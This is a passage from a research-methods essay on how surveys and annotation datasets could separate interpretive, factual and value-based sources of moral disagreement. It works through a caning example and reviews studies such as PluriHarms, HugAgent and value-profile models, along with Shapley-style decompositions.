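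This result is impressive, but the researchers scored each condition separately, not the change between conditions. In the earlier experiment, 74% of Group B accepted caning without the evidence and 70% accepted it with the evidence. A model that predicted 72% in both cases would be only two points off each time but would predict that the evidence had no effect. All the participants were also American, so the result does not show how well the model would do with groups in different countries.

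A direct test could borrow its design from *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), which used answers from 843 people in an American survey about new affordable housing. The question placed the housing either two miles or an eighth of a mile away. The researchers compared how much the distance changed the answers of homeowners and renters, and checked whether eight models showed the same difference. For caning, researchers could train a model on the original verdicts of Groups A and B, then compare its predictions with how each group responded to the evidence and to the rewording. If the model predicted both changes correctly for both groups, it would have captured something it could not have learned from their original verdicts.

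## What would respondents and annotators have to be asked?

To find out why Groups A and B disagree about caning, researchers would have to ask the same people for more than a verdict. They would need to know what act each person pictured, what effects she expects, how much she cares about those effects, and whether her verdict changes when the facts or the wording change. Here is a short questionnaire that covers all of this, with invented answers from a mother in Group A:

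| Part | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Is it wrong for a teacher to cane a disruptive pupil? | Wrong |
| Scene | What did you picture when you answered? Please describe the pupil, the teacher and the caning. | A boy of about nine who wouldn't stop talking. The teacher lost his temper and hit him six or seven times on the legs. |
| Estimates | Think of 100 pupils caned like that. How many would come to lasting harm? How many would behave better a month later? | 70 and 40 |
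| Supposed facts | Suppose that 10 of those 100 pupils came to lasting harm and 60 behaved better. Would the caning be wrong? How many harmed pupils did you have in mind as you answered? | Wrong; 10 |
| Trade-off | A school can afford one of two programs, neither of which involves punishment. One would save 10 pupils from lasting harm. The other would get 20 disruptive pupils to behave better. Which should it choose? What if the other program worked for 30? | Save the 10 pupils; if it worked for 30, choose the other program |
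| Rewording | Is it wrong for a teacher to give a disruptive pupil one light stroke on the palm, under written rules? Out of 100 such pupils, how many would come to lasting harm, and how many would behave better? | Not wrong; 10 and 50 |

### Reading one person's answers

This mother still says caning is "wrong" when asked to suppose that it harms only 10 pupils in 100. Her answer counts against the idea that she condemns caning because she expects it to do great harm. A researcher who saw only the first three parts might have drawn that conclusion.

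In the trade-off, she would rather save 10 pupils from harm than improve the behavior of 20, but she would rather improve the behavior of 30 than save the 10. She therefore weights harm between two and three times as heavily as benefit. Under the supposed facts, the weighted harm is at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is less than the benefit of 0.6. If she judged caning only by these two effects, she would have answered "not wrong".

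Something else about the scene must bother her. After the rewording, she accepts a light stroke under written rules, although she expects about the same results from it as she had just imagined for the beating. She seems to object to an angry man beating a child, regardless of how the child turns out.

That objection is a value, but it may not explain why the groups disagree. People in Group B who pictured a light stroke might condemn the angry beating too. If so, both groups hold the value and gave different verdicts because they pictured different canings. To check, researchers would have to describe her scene to people in Group B and ask for their verdicts.

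### How each question can fail

The verdict alone doesn't reveal the source of a disagreement, but it has to come first because the later questions could influence it. Even then, it may be unstable. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators, the people who label or rate items for a dataset. It cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If survey respondents were this inconsistent, many would give a different verdict on the rewording even if it made no difference to them. These changes would mostly cancel out across a group, but they could make a single record like this mother's misleading. Repeating the original question to some respondents at the end would show how common such changes are.

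Her description of the scene can reveal an interpretive source, but she may have pictured nothing in particular when she answered, and then invented a scene that fitted her verdict. Asking for the scene first would prevent this, but it would also make people imagine a specific caning when they otherwise might not have. Researchers could randomly assign half of the respondents to each order and compare the verdicts. They would still need to ask separately what people meant by "wrong", and if the answers were on a scale, they might also need anchoring vignettes.

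The estimates can reveal a factual source of disagreement only if people are picturing the same act. This mother's figure of 70 is for an angry beating. A father in Group B might say 10 because he pictured a light stroke, and the two might still agree about what each kind of caning does. The estimates for the rewording are better for comparing beliefs, since everyone has read the same description. Even there, one person may count a dread of school as lasting harm while another counts only a scar.

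A *conditional question* asks people what their verdict would be if a given fact were true. If people change their verdict when they suppose different facts, as most participants did in Wainryb's spanking study, the original verdict probably depended on what they believed. If they don't change it, they may have other grounds for it, or they may not have accepted the supposed facts. Someone who is certain that beatings scar children for life may read that 10 pupils were harmed and still assume that 70 were. Asking how many harmed pupils they had in mind could reveal this, although some people will just repeat the number they read.

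A conditional question that begins "Suppose that caning did no harm" might make people imagine a gentler caning, which would change their reading as well as their beliefs. The questionnaire avoids this by asking about "those 100 pupils", whom the respondent has already imagined. It also doesn't attribute the figures to a study, because people might argue with the study instead of answering.

The figures also have to be believable. Few people could seriously imagine that six or seven blows from an angry man never hurt anyone. Researchers could randomly assign different figures to different respondents. Suppose the benefit was always 60 in 100, and most of Group A accepted the caning only when it harmed fewer than 30, while most of Group B accepted it when it harmed fewer than 60. Group A would then seem to give harm twice as much weight, relative to benefit, as Group B.

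In *The Development of Perspective Taking*, Dixon and Moore (1990) used a similar method with children to separate information from weight. They told the children stories about a boy who emptied his toy box to clean his room, out of curiosity or to make a mess, and who either found some money or broke a lamp. The children rated how good or bad the boy was, and then how good or bad his mother would think he was. In some stories the mother knew everything the children knew, while in others she knew only the boy's intention or only the result.

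When the mother knew everything, information couldn't explain a difference between a child's own rating and the one the child expected from her, so Dixon and Moore attributed it to the weight given to intentions and results. The 17 children who were best at the task gave more weight to intentions in their own ratings and more weight to results in the ratings they expected from the mother. When she didn't know the boy's intention, it didn't affect the rating they expected from her.

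These ratings show what children think mothers would say, which may not be what mothers think. Dixon and Moore also acknowledge that their design can't fully isolate weight. The broken lamp might influence one child more than others because she cares more about results, or because she thinks a broken lamp is a worse result.

The trade-off in the caning questionnaire has the same problem. It can reveal an evaluative source of disagreement, and it leaves out punishment so that people's opinions of caning don't affect their answers. But someone who seems to give harm three times the weight of benefit may only be imagining a worse harm than her neighbor is. The trade-off also misses any value it doesn't mention, so this mother's answers don't show that she objects to a teacher hitting a child in anger.

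If the gap closes once everyone judges the same light stroke, the disagreement may have had an interpretive source, but people with different values may also find it easier to agree about a mild act. The mother estimates that a light stroke would harm 10 pupils in 100, the figure she had just read in the supposed facts. She may have repeated it only because it was fresh in her mind. Xu and Jurgens list question order and fatigue among the things that change annotators' answers. Putting the rewording before the supposed facts for half the respondents would show whether order mattered here.

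### Follow-up probes in cross-national surveys

Survey researchers already use questions like the one about the scene, which they call *probes*. Behr and Neuert (2023) define probing as asking follow-up questions, either right after an answer or at the end of the interview, to learn how people understood a question and reached their answer. Interviewers used to do this in person. *Web probing* (Behr, Meitinger and colleagues, 2017) gives guidelines for probing in online surveys, which make it easier to probe people in several countries at once.

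The World Association for Public Opinion Research published details of one such study, *Using Web Probing to Elucidate Respondents' Understanding of "Minorities"*. In June 2014, researchers asked 2,689 people in Germany, Britain, Mexico, Spain and the United States to rate, on a seven-point scale, how important it was for the authorities to respect and protect the rights of minorities. The American average was 6.1, and Spain's average differed from those of the other countries.

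The researchers couldn't tell whether this difference, or the similarity between the other countries, meant anything without knowing which minorities people had in mind. So after the rating, they asked people which groups they had been thinking of. People in the five countries were thinking of slightly different kinds of minorities, so an American and a German who both answered 6 might have been supporting the rights of different people. The participants were not a random sample of each country, so their answers are better evidence that such differences exist than of how common they are.

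Differences in meaning can also be larger. *Item comparability in cross-national surveys* (Behr, Braun and colleagues, 2012) asked people in six countries what they understood by civil disobedience. Those who associated it with violence or destruction were mainly in the United States and Canada. An American who opposes a right to civil disobedience may be thinking of smashed windows, while a supporter elsewhere is thinking of a sit-in.

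Probes can show that people had different things in mind, but not that this is why they answered differently. Someone who thinks of smashed windows might oppose sit-ins too. Rewording the question can help researchers find out. Braun, Meitinger and Behr combined the two methods in a survey about the best way for men and women to divide work. In five countries, half of the respondents answered the original question and half answered a version with an extra option, that each family should find its own solution. Nobody saw both versions, so one answer couldn't influence the other, but researchers can't see which individuals would have changed their answers.

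### Where annotation schemes put facts and values

AI developers ask annotators for similar judgments, such as whether a comment is hateful, and usually keep only the answers. To explain why annotators disagree, researchers often use the *triangle of reference*, which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed in 2015. They attribute disagreement to the input (the text being labeled), the task (the instructions and possible answers) or the annotator.

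*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of why annotators disagree. If a text begins "Berlin decided", some annotators will label Berlin as a place and others as an organization, unless the instructions tell them which to choose. A slur may be hateful or friendly depending on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal. Annotators may also disagree because of their background, mood or experience.

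In the caning case, interpretive differences could come from the input or the task, for example if people pictured different canings or used the answer scale differently. Factual and evaluative differences would both count as annotator factors. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) includes background knowledge and beliefs among these factors, along with attention and how annotators understand the task. Xu and Jurgens include moral values, along with personality, demographic traits and inconsistent answers. A developer who learned that people disagree about caning because of "annotator factors" wouldn't know whether evidence about caning's effects could bring them closer together.

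This grouping probably seemed adequate for the tasks many of these researchers had in mind. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) identified ten causes of disagreement in a task where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from Jayaweera and Dorr, annotators read that John likes Mary and decide whether this contradicts the statement that he doesn't know her. Their answers may depend on whether they think of Mary as a friend or as a celebrity John admires, but hardly on their values. Values matter much more when people rate hate speech or harm.

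Khurana and colleagues add a distinction between ambiguous input, which lacks information that readers need, and "polyphonic" input, which is clear but open to several valid opinions. Their example of the latter is "I hate boomers", because people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. After examining the experiments in 64 papers, they concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to this distinction. The distinction could help separate interpretive sources of disagreement from the others, but opinions about polyphonic input could still differ because people disagree about facts or values. Even the disagreement about boomers may partly be about what "hate speech" means.

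Jayaweera and Dorr write that there is no established method for telling whether a disagreement came from an ambiguous text, unclear guidelines or the annotators themselves. They also point out that annotators sometimes choose the same label but understand the text differently, which nobody could discover from the labels alone.

### Instructions that invite or suppress annotators' views

The instructions influence how much annotators disagree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish *descriptive* instructions, which invite annotators to give their own views, from *prescriptive* ones, which tell them to apply a given standard. They had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The other two said whether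 it met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for annotators giving their own views, 0.15 for those with the short definition and 0.78 for those with detailed guidelines, so the short definition was not enough to make people apply the same standard. Adding a line to the caning survey about what "wrong" means might not remove an interpretive source of disagreement either.

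Detailed guidelines can produce agreement without changing what anyone believes or values. If researchers asked Groups A and B whether a caning broke a school's written rules, nearly everyone might give the same answer, but that agreement would not explain why the groups disagree about whether caning is wrong. Descriptive instructions preserve the disagreement but don't explain it, because, as Röttger and colleagues note, a difference between annotators' labels could reflect a real difference in their views or a mistake.

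Developers who use guidelines could at least record which guideline an annotator relied on for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends this and points out that the usual methods lose it. The record would show how an annotator applied the guidelines, but not what she thinks of them.

Annotators also disagree when they compare two answers from an AI model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of these comparisons and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They sorted the reasons into ten categories. The most common was the answers' length or level of detail, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in one dataset and 44% in the other. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%.

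Zhang and colleagues worked out these reasons by reading the requests and answers, without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers independently chose reasons for the same examples, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A single category can also include all three sources of moral disagreement. One request they classified under safety was for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One AI answer said there were none, and the other suggested some. An annotator might have preferred the first answer because she thinks hitting a dog doesn't train it, because she thinks it is cruel even if it works, or because she took "physically discipline" to mean a beating while the other annotators took it to mean a tug on the leash.

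### What PluriHarms records about annotators

Xu and Jurgens note that few datasets with individual annotators' answers include information about who the annotators are. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) includes a great deal. The researchers collected demographic information from 100 Americans and gave them questionnaires about their values, moral foundations, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. These annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100. The instructions held one fact constant by telling them to imagine that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate response.

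Annotators weren't asked why they gave each rating, who they thought was making the request, or what they expected to happen, and researchers can't work out the answers from the ratings. The dataset lists possible harmful effects of each request, but an AI model generated them, so they may not be the effects that annotators had in mind. One of the requests that divided annotators most was about academic literature on objects people use to harm themselves. Some annotators may have pictured a nurse writing an essay, and others a teenager in distress. Two annotators who both pictured the teenager might have disagreed about whether the answer would put her in more danger.

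Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who used social media more or had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

As Li and colleagues note, the requests ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, so most of the variation was between requests, and no trait of an annotator could explain that. The results therefore don't show that values hardly matter. Li and colleagues also combined 21 psychological measures into three broad factors, which makes it difficult to tell which values influenced the ratings. The effect of education could come from values or from factual beliefs, since educated people may differ from others in both.

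Li and colleagues also tested how well language models could predict individual ratings. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by about 20 points on average when it was given the person's ratings of 100 other requests, and by about 25 points when it was given only the average annotator's ratings. When the model first summarized the person's "underlying values and beliefs" and based its predictions on that summary, they were off by about 23 points. Annotators therefore seem to differ in fairly consistent ways. But the summary listed values and beliefs together, and nobody asked the annotators whether it was accurate.

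### Discarding or keeping the reasons

Some researchers deliberately ignore reasons. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a language model keeps the same position when two prompts push it in opposite directions. Its roughly 115,000 pairs of prompts are based on Wikipedia sections about controversies. In one pair, the model has to explain why sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and then why they are a necessary part of economic development. Another language model judges whether the two responses agree, and the researchers checked its judgments against 200 human annotations.

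They told these annotators that two people agree if both say X is wrong, even if they give different reasons. This makes sense for a test of whether a model changes its position. But a model might condemn caning in one response because it never improves behavior, and in the other because good behavior that comes from fear is worthless. The annotators would count this as agreement, even though the model would have contradicted itself about whether caning works.

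The same rule would be a serious problem in a study of moral disagreement, because it would give the same label to the mother who objects to an angry beating and a neighbor who thinks caning is useless. The labels alone wouldn't show that evidence about the effects of caning might change the neighbor's mind but not the mother's.

For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators write out the unstated parts of arguments in tweets about immigration and Covid-19. One tweet calls a vaccine useless and says that whoever made it compulsory should go to jail. The missing premise is that making it compulsory was morally wrong. Writing out this premise separates a factual claim about the vaccine from a moral claim about the mandate. Five annotators and two reviewers took four months to cover 1,482 tweets. Agreement between the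 annotators was moderate, at 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

These annotators had to reconstruct other people's reasoning, and outsiders often disagree about what someone's reasons are. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas into politics. One annotator thought the argument rested on universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, while another thought it rested on achievement and personal security. Asking people for their own reasons avoids this problem, although they may not know why they reached a verdict.

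### What the extra answers would cost

Each respondent to the caning questionnaire gives eleven answers instead of one. Surveying 1,000 people in each of the two groups would produce 20,000 extra answers, including 2,000 descriptions of scenes that someone would have to read and classify.

Annotators in the PluriHarms study typically took 65 minutes to give about 220 answers, or about 18 seconds each, and earned $15 an hour. At that speed and pay, ten extra answers would take roughly three minutes and cost 75 cents per person, or $1,500 for 2,000 people. The real cost would be higher, because describing a scene takes longer than choosing a number, and someone would have to be paid to classify the descriptions.

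Asking extra questions about every item in a large dataset would take a lot of time. Answering ten more questions about each of the 150 requests in PluriHarms would have taken each annotator another seven and a half hours. Instead, each annotator could answer the extra questions about five randomly chosen requests, which would take about 15 minutes. The 100 annotators would produce 500 complete sets of answers, or about three per request. That would be too few to explain the disagreement about any particular request, but it could show which sources of disagreement were common across the dataset.

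The caning survey could also ask all 2,000 people for a verdict but put the other questions only to a random subsample of 200 from each group, reducing the number of extra answers from 20,000 to 4,000. The margin of error would still be about 4 percentage points for the original gap, but it would be about 10 points for the gap after the supposed facts or the rewording. The subsample would be large enough to show that a 40-point gap had closed, but the researchers could easily miss a change of five points.

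The researchers would have to choose these 400 people at random, because volunteers might have stronger views or more free time than everyone else. Each person should also answer the whole questionnaire, so that the researchers can check whether the people who pictured a beating were the ones who answered "wrong". Dividing the questions among different people would be less tiring, but it would show only what each group pictured and expected on average.

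## What would a model of the reasons have to contain?

Researchers would learn from the caning questionnaire what each person pictured, what effects she expected and something about what she values. To use these answers to explain a gap between groups, they would also need a model, which here means a rule for how what a person pictures, expects and values combines to produce her verdict.

For the mother in Group A, the model has to include her reading of the question, her beliefs about the caning she pictured and her priority weights. She might multiply the chance of harm by the weight she gives to harm, add an extra amount if the teacher is angry, and answer "wrong" if the total exceeds the chance of benefit times its weight. The model needs the extra amount for anger because she condemned the beating even under the supposed facts, where its benefit outweighed its harm.

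Her neighbors may picture something else, expect other effects or have other weights. A group's response distribution averages over all these combinations:

$$P(y \mid q, g) = \sum_{r,\,b,\,w} P(r, b, w \mid q, g)\; P(y \mid r, b, w)$$

The left side is the share of group *g* that gives answer *y* to question *q*. The first factor on the right is the share of the group that has reading *r*, beliefs *b* and weights *w*. The second is the probability that someone with that combination answers *y*. It is a probability because people sometimes answer inconsistently.

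The second factor doesn't depend on the group, so under the model, people with the same reading, beliefs and weights answer alike whichever group they belong to. If such people in Groups A and B still answered differently, the model would be missing something, such as a value nobody asked about or a difference in how the groups use the answer scale.

The model also predicts that new information from researchers should change people's beliefs but not their weights, while a rewording should change what they picture.

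Researchers need to know which beliefs and weights occur together in the same person. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people put the chance of harm at 0.6 and half at 0.3. Half give harm a weight of 2 and half a weight of 1, and everyone puts the chance of benefit at 0.7, with a weight of 1. Only people with both the higher estimate and the higher weight answer "wrong", since 2 × 0.6 is more than 0.7 but 1 × 0.6 and 2 × 0.3 are not. In the first group, the people who expect more harm also give it more weight, so 50% of the group answers "wrong". In the second group, the people who expect more harm give it less weight, so nobody does. Separate tables of beliefs and weights would be identical for the two groups, despite the 50-point gap in their answers.

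### What data determine each part

Researchers can't separate beliefs from weights using verdicts alone, because the model multiplies the two together. They therefore have to measure beliefs directly, and existing datasets often lack these measurements. *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset for aligning AI models with people's values, draws on 59 groups of international survey questions. It includes only questions about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing, and leaves out those about factual perceptions. That makes sense for teaching values to an AI model, but explaining why two countries disagree would also require the factual questions.

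Once researchers know a person's beliefs, or state the facts in the question, each answer limits what the person's weights could be, as the trade-off did for the mother. Asking more questions with different figures would narrow the range. It could also show that no single ratio of weights fits all of the person's verdicts, in which case the person may have a value that the model lacks.

Researchers can infer only the ratio of the weights a person gives to harm and benefit, since doubling both would change none of the person's verdicts. To compare groups, they can set the weight of benefit to 1 for everyone. A higher weight for harm in Group A could then mean that its members care more about harm or less about benefit.

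Since the 1950s, psychologists have estimated how much weight people give to different factors by analyzing many of their judgments. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe an early study by one of Hammond's students, in which 10 clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. From the judgments of 39 patients, the researchers estimated how much weight each clinician gave to features of the responses. They then used those weights to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.85.

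That study had an advantage over most moral surveys, because the researchers knew what information each clinician was using. A survey can come close by telling respondents the effects of each caning. Even then, good predictions wouldn't prove that people add up weighted effects in their heads. Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasized this kind of model, and other researchers have since built successful models that use simpler rules.

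People's judgments of single cases may not reveal some of their values, however many cases they judge. A father might want the school to cane rich and poor pupils equally often. Researchers could not learn this by asking him about individual pupils, so they would have to ask about the school's whole policy. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, studied this problem for automated decision rules, such as a rule for whom a runaway trolley should spare. They proved that choices between two options in one case at a time are not enough to identify some priorities about a rule as a whole.

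Flanigan and Si also question whether people can always choose. Someone forced to say whether a trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers may answer arbitrarily, and a researcher could mistake that answer for a settled priority. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. A caning survey could offer "I can't decide" as an answer, but the model would then have to predict when people choose it.

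For readings, the most useful data come from randomly varying the wording. Suppose 70% of Group A answers "wrong" to the original question. Among members whom the researchers randomly chose to receive other versions, 90% call an angry beating wrong and 30% call a light stroke wrong. If everyone who got the original question pictured one of these two scenes, and *s* is the share who pictured the beating, then

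$$0.9\,s + 0.3\,(1 - s) = 0.7 \quad\text{so}\quad s = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Suppose Group B gives the same answers as Group A to the two specific versions, but only 30% of its members answer "wrong" to the original. By the same calculation, nobody in Group B pictured a beating, and the whole 40-point gap comes from interpretation. This assumes that people who pictured a beating would judge both versions much as everyone else does. Researchers could check the result against people's own descriptions of what they pictured.

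### How much of a gap comes from each source?

If researchers have a number for every part, they can try to split the gap between two groups into its sources. For example, a simple score for how bad caning seems to a group could be the weight the group gives to harm times the chance of harm it expects. Group A gives harm a weight of 3 and puts its chance at 0.6, so its score is 1.8. Group B gives harm a weight of 2 and puts its chance at 0.3, so its score is 0.6, which leaves a gap of 1.2.

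| | Chance of harm 0.3 | Chance of harm 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 2 | 0.6 (Group B) | 1.2 |
| Weight 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 (Group A) |

Suppose we replace Group B's beliefs with Group A's. Group B's score rises from 0.6 to 1.2, so beliefs seem to account for 0.6 of the difference between the groups, and weights for the other 0.6. But if we replace the weights first, the score rises only to 0.9. Weights then account for 0.3 and beliefs for 0.9. Beliefs therefore explain half or three-quarters of the difference, depending on the order.

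The order matters because a higher estimate of harm makes more difference to people who mind harm more. In *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, the economist Biewen (2012) proposes reporting this *interaction* separately. Changing only beliefs adds 0.6, changing only weights adds 0.3, and changing both adds another 0.3 that neither change produces alone. Biewen also proves that, for any number of factors, the order matters unless all such interactions are zero. Economists face the same problem when they ask why men earn more than women on average. Part of the gap may exist only because men both have more of the characteristics that employers reward and get a higher reward for them.

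Researchers who want a single figure often average over all the possible orders, a method based on the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's way of dividing a payoff among players. For beliefs, this gives

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.9}{2} = 0.75$$

which leaves 0.45 for weights. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that it is the only method that meets four conditions. The contributions add up to the total, the order doesn't affect them, a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the contributions are linear in the outcome, so that doubling it doubles them all.

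These conditions are reasonable, but the result is still a convention. It splits the 0.3 interaction equally between beliefs and weights, although the interaction exists only because the groups differ in both.

The average can also leave out what someone trying to change people's minds would need to know. Suppose people answer "wrong" only when their score is above 1.5, so everyone in Group A does and nobody in Group B does. If Group B adopted Group A's beliefs, its score would be 1.2 and nobody's verdict would change, but if Group A adopted Group B's beliefs, its score would fall to 0.9 and everyone's verdict would change. The Shapley method credits beliefs with half of the gap whichever group we start from. Biewen compares such cases to a result that two people can achieve only together, and thinks it is nonsensical to ask what percentage each contributed. Reporting all four scores in the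 table would be more informative.

Adding readings can change the result completely. Suppose people in Group A had pictured six strokes and thought that each one adds 0.1 to the chance of lasting harm, while people in Group B had pictured two strokes and thought that each one adds 0.15. The scores are the same as before:

$$\text{Group A: } 3 \times 0.1 \times 6 = 1.8$$

$$\text{Group B: } 2 \times 0.15 \times 2 = 0.6$$

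There are now three differences, which can change in six orders. Averaged over all six, readings contribute 1.23, weights 0.48 and beliefs −0.52. Beliefs contribute a negative amount because Group B expects more harm from a stroke than Group A does. If Group A came to share Group B's belief, the difference between the scores would grow from 1.2 to 2.1. A researcher who never asked how many strokes people had pictured would have attributed 0.75 to beliefs and might have recommended an information campaign.

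### Systems that represent reasons

Several recent AI systems represent people's reasons as well as their answers. Of these, TruthSplit (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026), which began as a student project at the University of St. Gallen, has the categories closest to the three sources. It analyzes an argument from six worldviews: Libertarian, Religious-Conservative, Ecological Social-Democrat, Populist-Nationalist, Communist and Neo-Reactionary. Each has a written profile with weighted values, principles and definitions of disputed words. For example, the Libertarian profile defines freedom as the absence of coercion, while social democrats understand it as the capability to flourish.

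A user enters a text, such as an argument for a universal basic income, and chooses up to three worldviews. A language model works out whether each would support the claim and why, and sorts their disagreements into four types. *Value conflicts* and *priority differences* are evaluative, and *definition differences* are interpretive. *Assumption gaps* can involve factual or moral assumptions, so a user can't tell from that label whether evidence could help.

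The system also treats the text's premises as facts that all the worldviews share. If someone entered an argument that caning is acceptable because it improves behavior, the analysis would start by assuming that it does. That is a poor starting point for a dispute like the one in Wainryb's spanking study, where people disagreed about whether the punishment improves behavior.

Stieger and colleagues tested the system with three philosophy students, whom they treated as experts, and 52 other people from academic backgrounds. All described themselves as politically centrist. The larger group rated their understanding of the analysis of disagreements at 4.07 out of 5. The experts also rated how important 16 ideological dimensions were to each worldview. Their ratings correlated with the scores in the profiles at only 0.33, but the experts also differed from each other by at least 5 points on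 a 10-point scale in 39% of cases.

The researchers say they evaluated whether the analyses were useful and easy to interpret, and left checking whether the explanations are correct for future work. An explanation can be clear and still be wrong about why real libertarians and social democrats disagree. To check an explanation, researchers could ask people who hold these views about their own beliefs, definitions and priorities, and compare the answers with the profiles.

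Other systems start from real people. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. They then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this description. The data included political opinions, moral judgments and ratings of hate speech.

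On the four largest datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings, measured by how much they improved predictions. They were also more informative than demographic details on every dataset that included such details, except OpinionQA, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. The second model's predictions changed sensibly with the descriptions. The model predicted a 94% chance that a person would call refusing a vaccine immoral when the description emphasized the collective good, and a 92% chance that the person would call it moral when the description emphasized individual liberty.

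These profiles are still guesses based on answers alone. A woman who refuses vaccines may value liberty no more than her neighbors do, but believe that vaccines are dangerous. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily. The profiles can also mix sources of disagreement. One profile for people who rated toxic language included both "High tolerance for offensive language", which is a value, and "Narrow definition of toxicity", which is a way of reading the question.

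Asking people for their reasons avoids some of this guesswork. *PrimeX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) contains 30 opinions from each of 858 Americans, who also explained nine of their opinions in their own words. One person favored using animals in research because most vaccines and cancer drugs had come from animal trials. Another opposed it because animals have emotions like ours and having power over them doesn't entitle us to hurt them. The first reason is mostly a factual belief, while the second combines a factual belief with a value.

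The explanations helped a little. Given a person's demographic details and nine of her opinions, GPT-4o predicted 45.2% of her other opinions correctly. Adding her explanations raised this to 48.1%, while adding explanations that a model had written for her raised it only to 46.3%. For predictions about different topics, even explanations combined with a survey of people's general beliefs about the world raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%. This may be because many reasons contain beliefs about one topic, and someone's beliefs about animal trials, for example, reveal little about her views on economic inequality.

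### A fair test against a model fitted only to answers

A model of the reasons should be most useful for predicting how verdicts change. The nearest existing test is *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which asked 54 people for their views on healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and how much various reasons mattered to them. It also asked how their views would change under new conditions, for example if surveillance cameras kept footage for only two days. Language models read interviews with each person and tried to predict these changes.

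The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave answers close enough to count as correct 68.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for random guessing. When 13 of the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time. The models' main mistake was failing to predict that a person's view would change. In healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, but when it detected a change, it usually got the direction right. Newer models may do better.

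This test doesn't separate the three sources. A person may say privacy matters a great deal to her view of cameras because she values privacy highly or because she believes cameras seriously threaten it, so her rating resembles the product of a weight and a belief. Keeping footage for only two days also changes the policy she is judging, and the researchers didn't test rewordings that leave the policy the same.

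A fairer test for caning could begin by giving the questionnaire to 1,200 people in each group. Two weeks later, the researchers would randomly assign each person to answer the original question again, the question with new information, or a reworded question. The new information and wording should differ from anything in the questionnaire, so that no model has already been fitted to the answers. For example, the new wording could describe three hard strokes from a calm teacher.

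One competitor would be fitted only to verdicts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible design, which groups annotators who tend to agree, using only their labels and anonymous identity numbers. The verdict-only model should get as many answers per person as the model of the reasons, for example by adding ten verdicts on other punishments. Otherwise the model of the reasons might win only because it had more data. Another competitor could be a language model that reads the whole questionnaire but doesn't use the formula, which would show whether the formula helps.

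The researchers should score how well each model predicts both each group's verdicts and the change in those verdicts, and include a model that always predicts no change as a baseline. With 400 people per version in each group, the margin of error for a change would be about 7 percentage points, so the information and the rewording would have to move verdicts by considerably more than that.

Researchers should also ask people who receive the information what they now believe. If the model of the reasons predicts their verdicts badly, researchers could rerun it with these new beliefs as inputs. If the new predictions are accurate, the model's error was in estimating how many people would accept the evidence. If they are still inaccurate, the model is probably wrong about how beliefs lead to verdicts.

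A model given only the original verdicts has to predict the same response to the light-stroke rewording in the facts, values and readings worlds, so it will be badly wrong in at least one. The model of the reasons could do better. The extra verdicts on other punishments might help the verdict-only model, and the test would measure how much.

Another check would be to give the model of the reasons a different person's answers about what she pictured, believed and valued. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o an interview with the wrong person, its accuracy at predicting changes fell from 63% to 39%. If a similar swap between two members of Group A did not change the caning predictions, the model would be using information about the group rather than the reasons each person gave.

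## Can facts, values and interpretations always be told apart?

A model of the reasons needs separate entries for what a person pictures, believes and values. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that moral thinking divides this neatly, and their doubts apply equally to the model and the caning questionnaire.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

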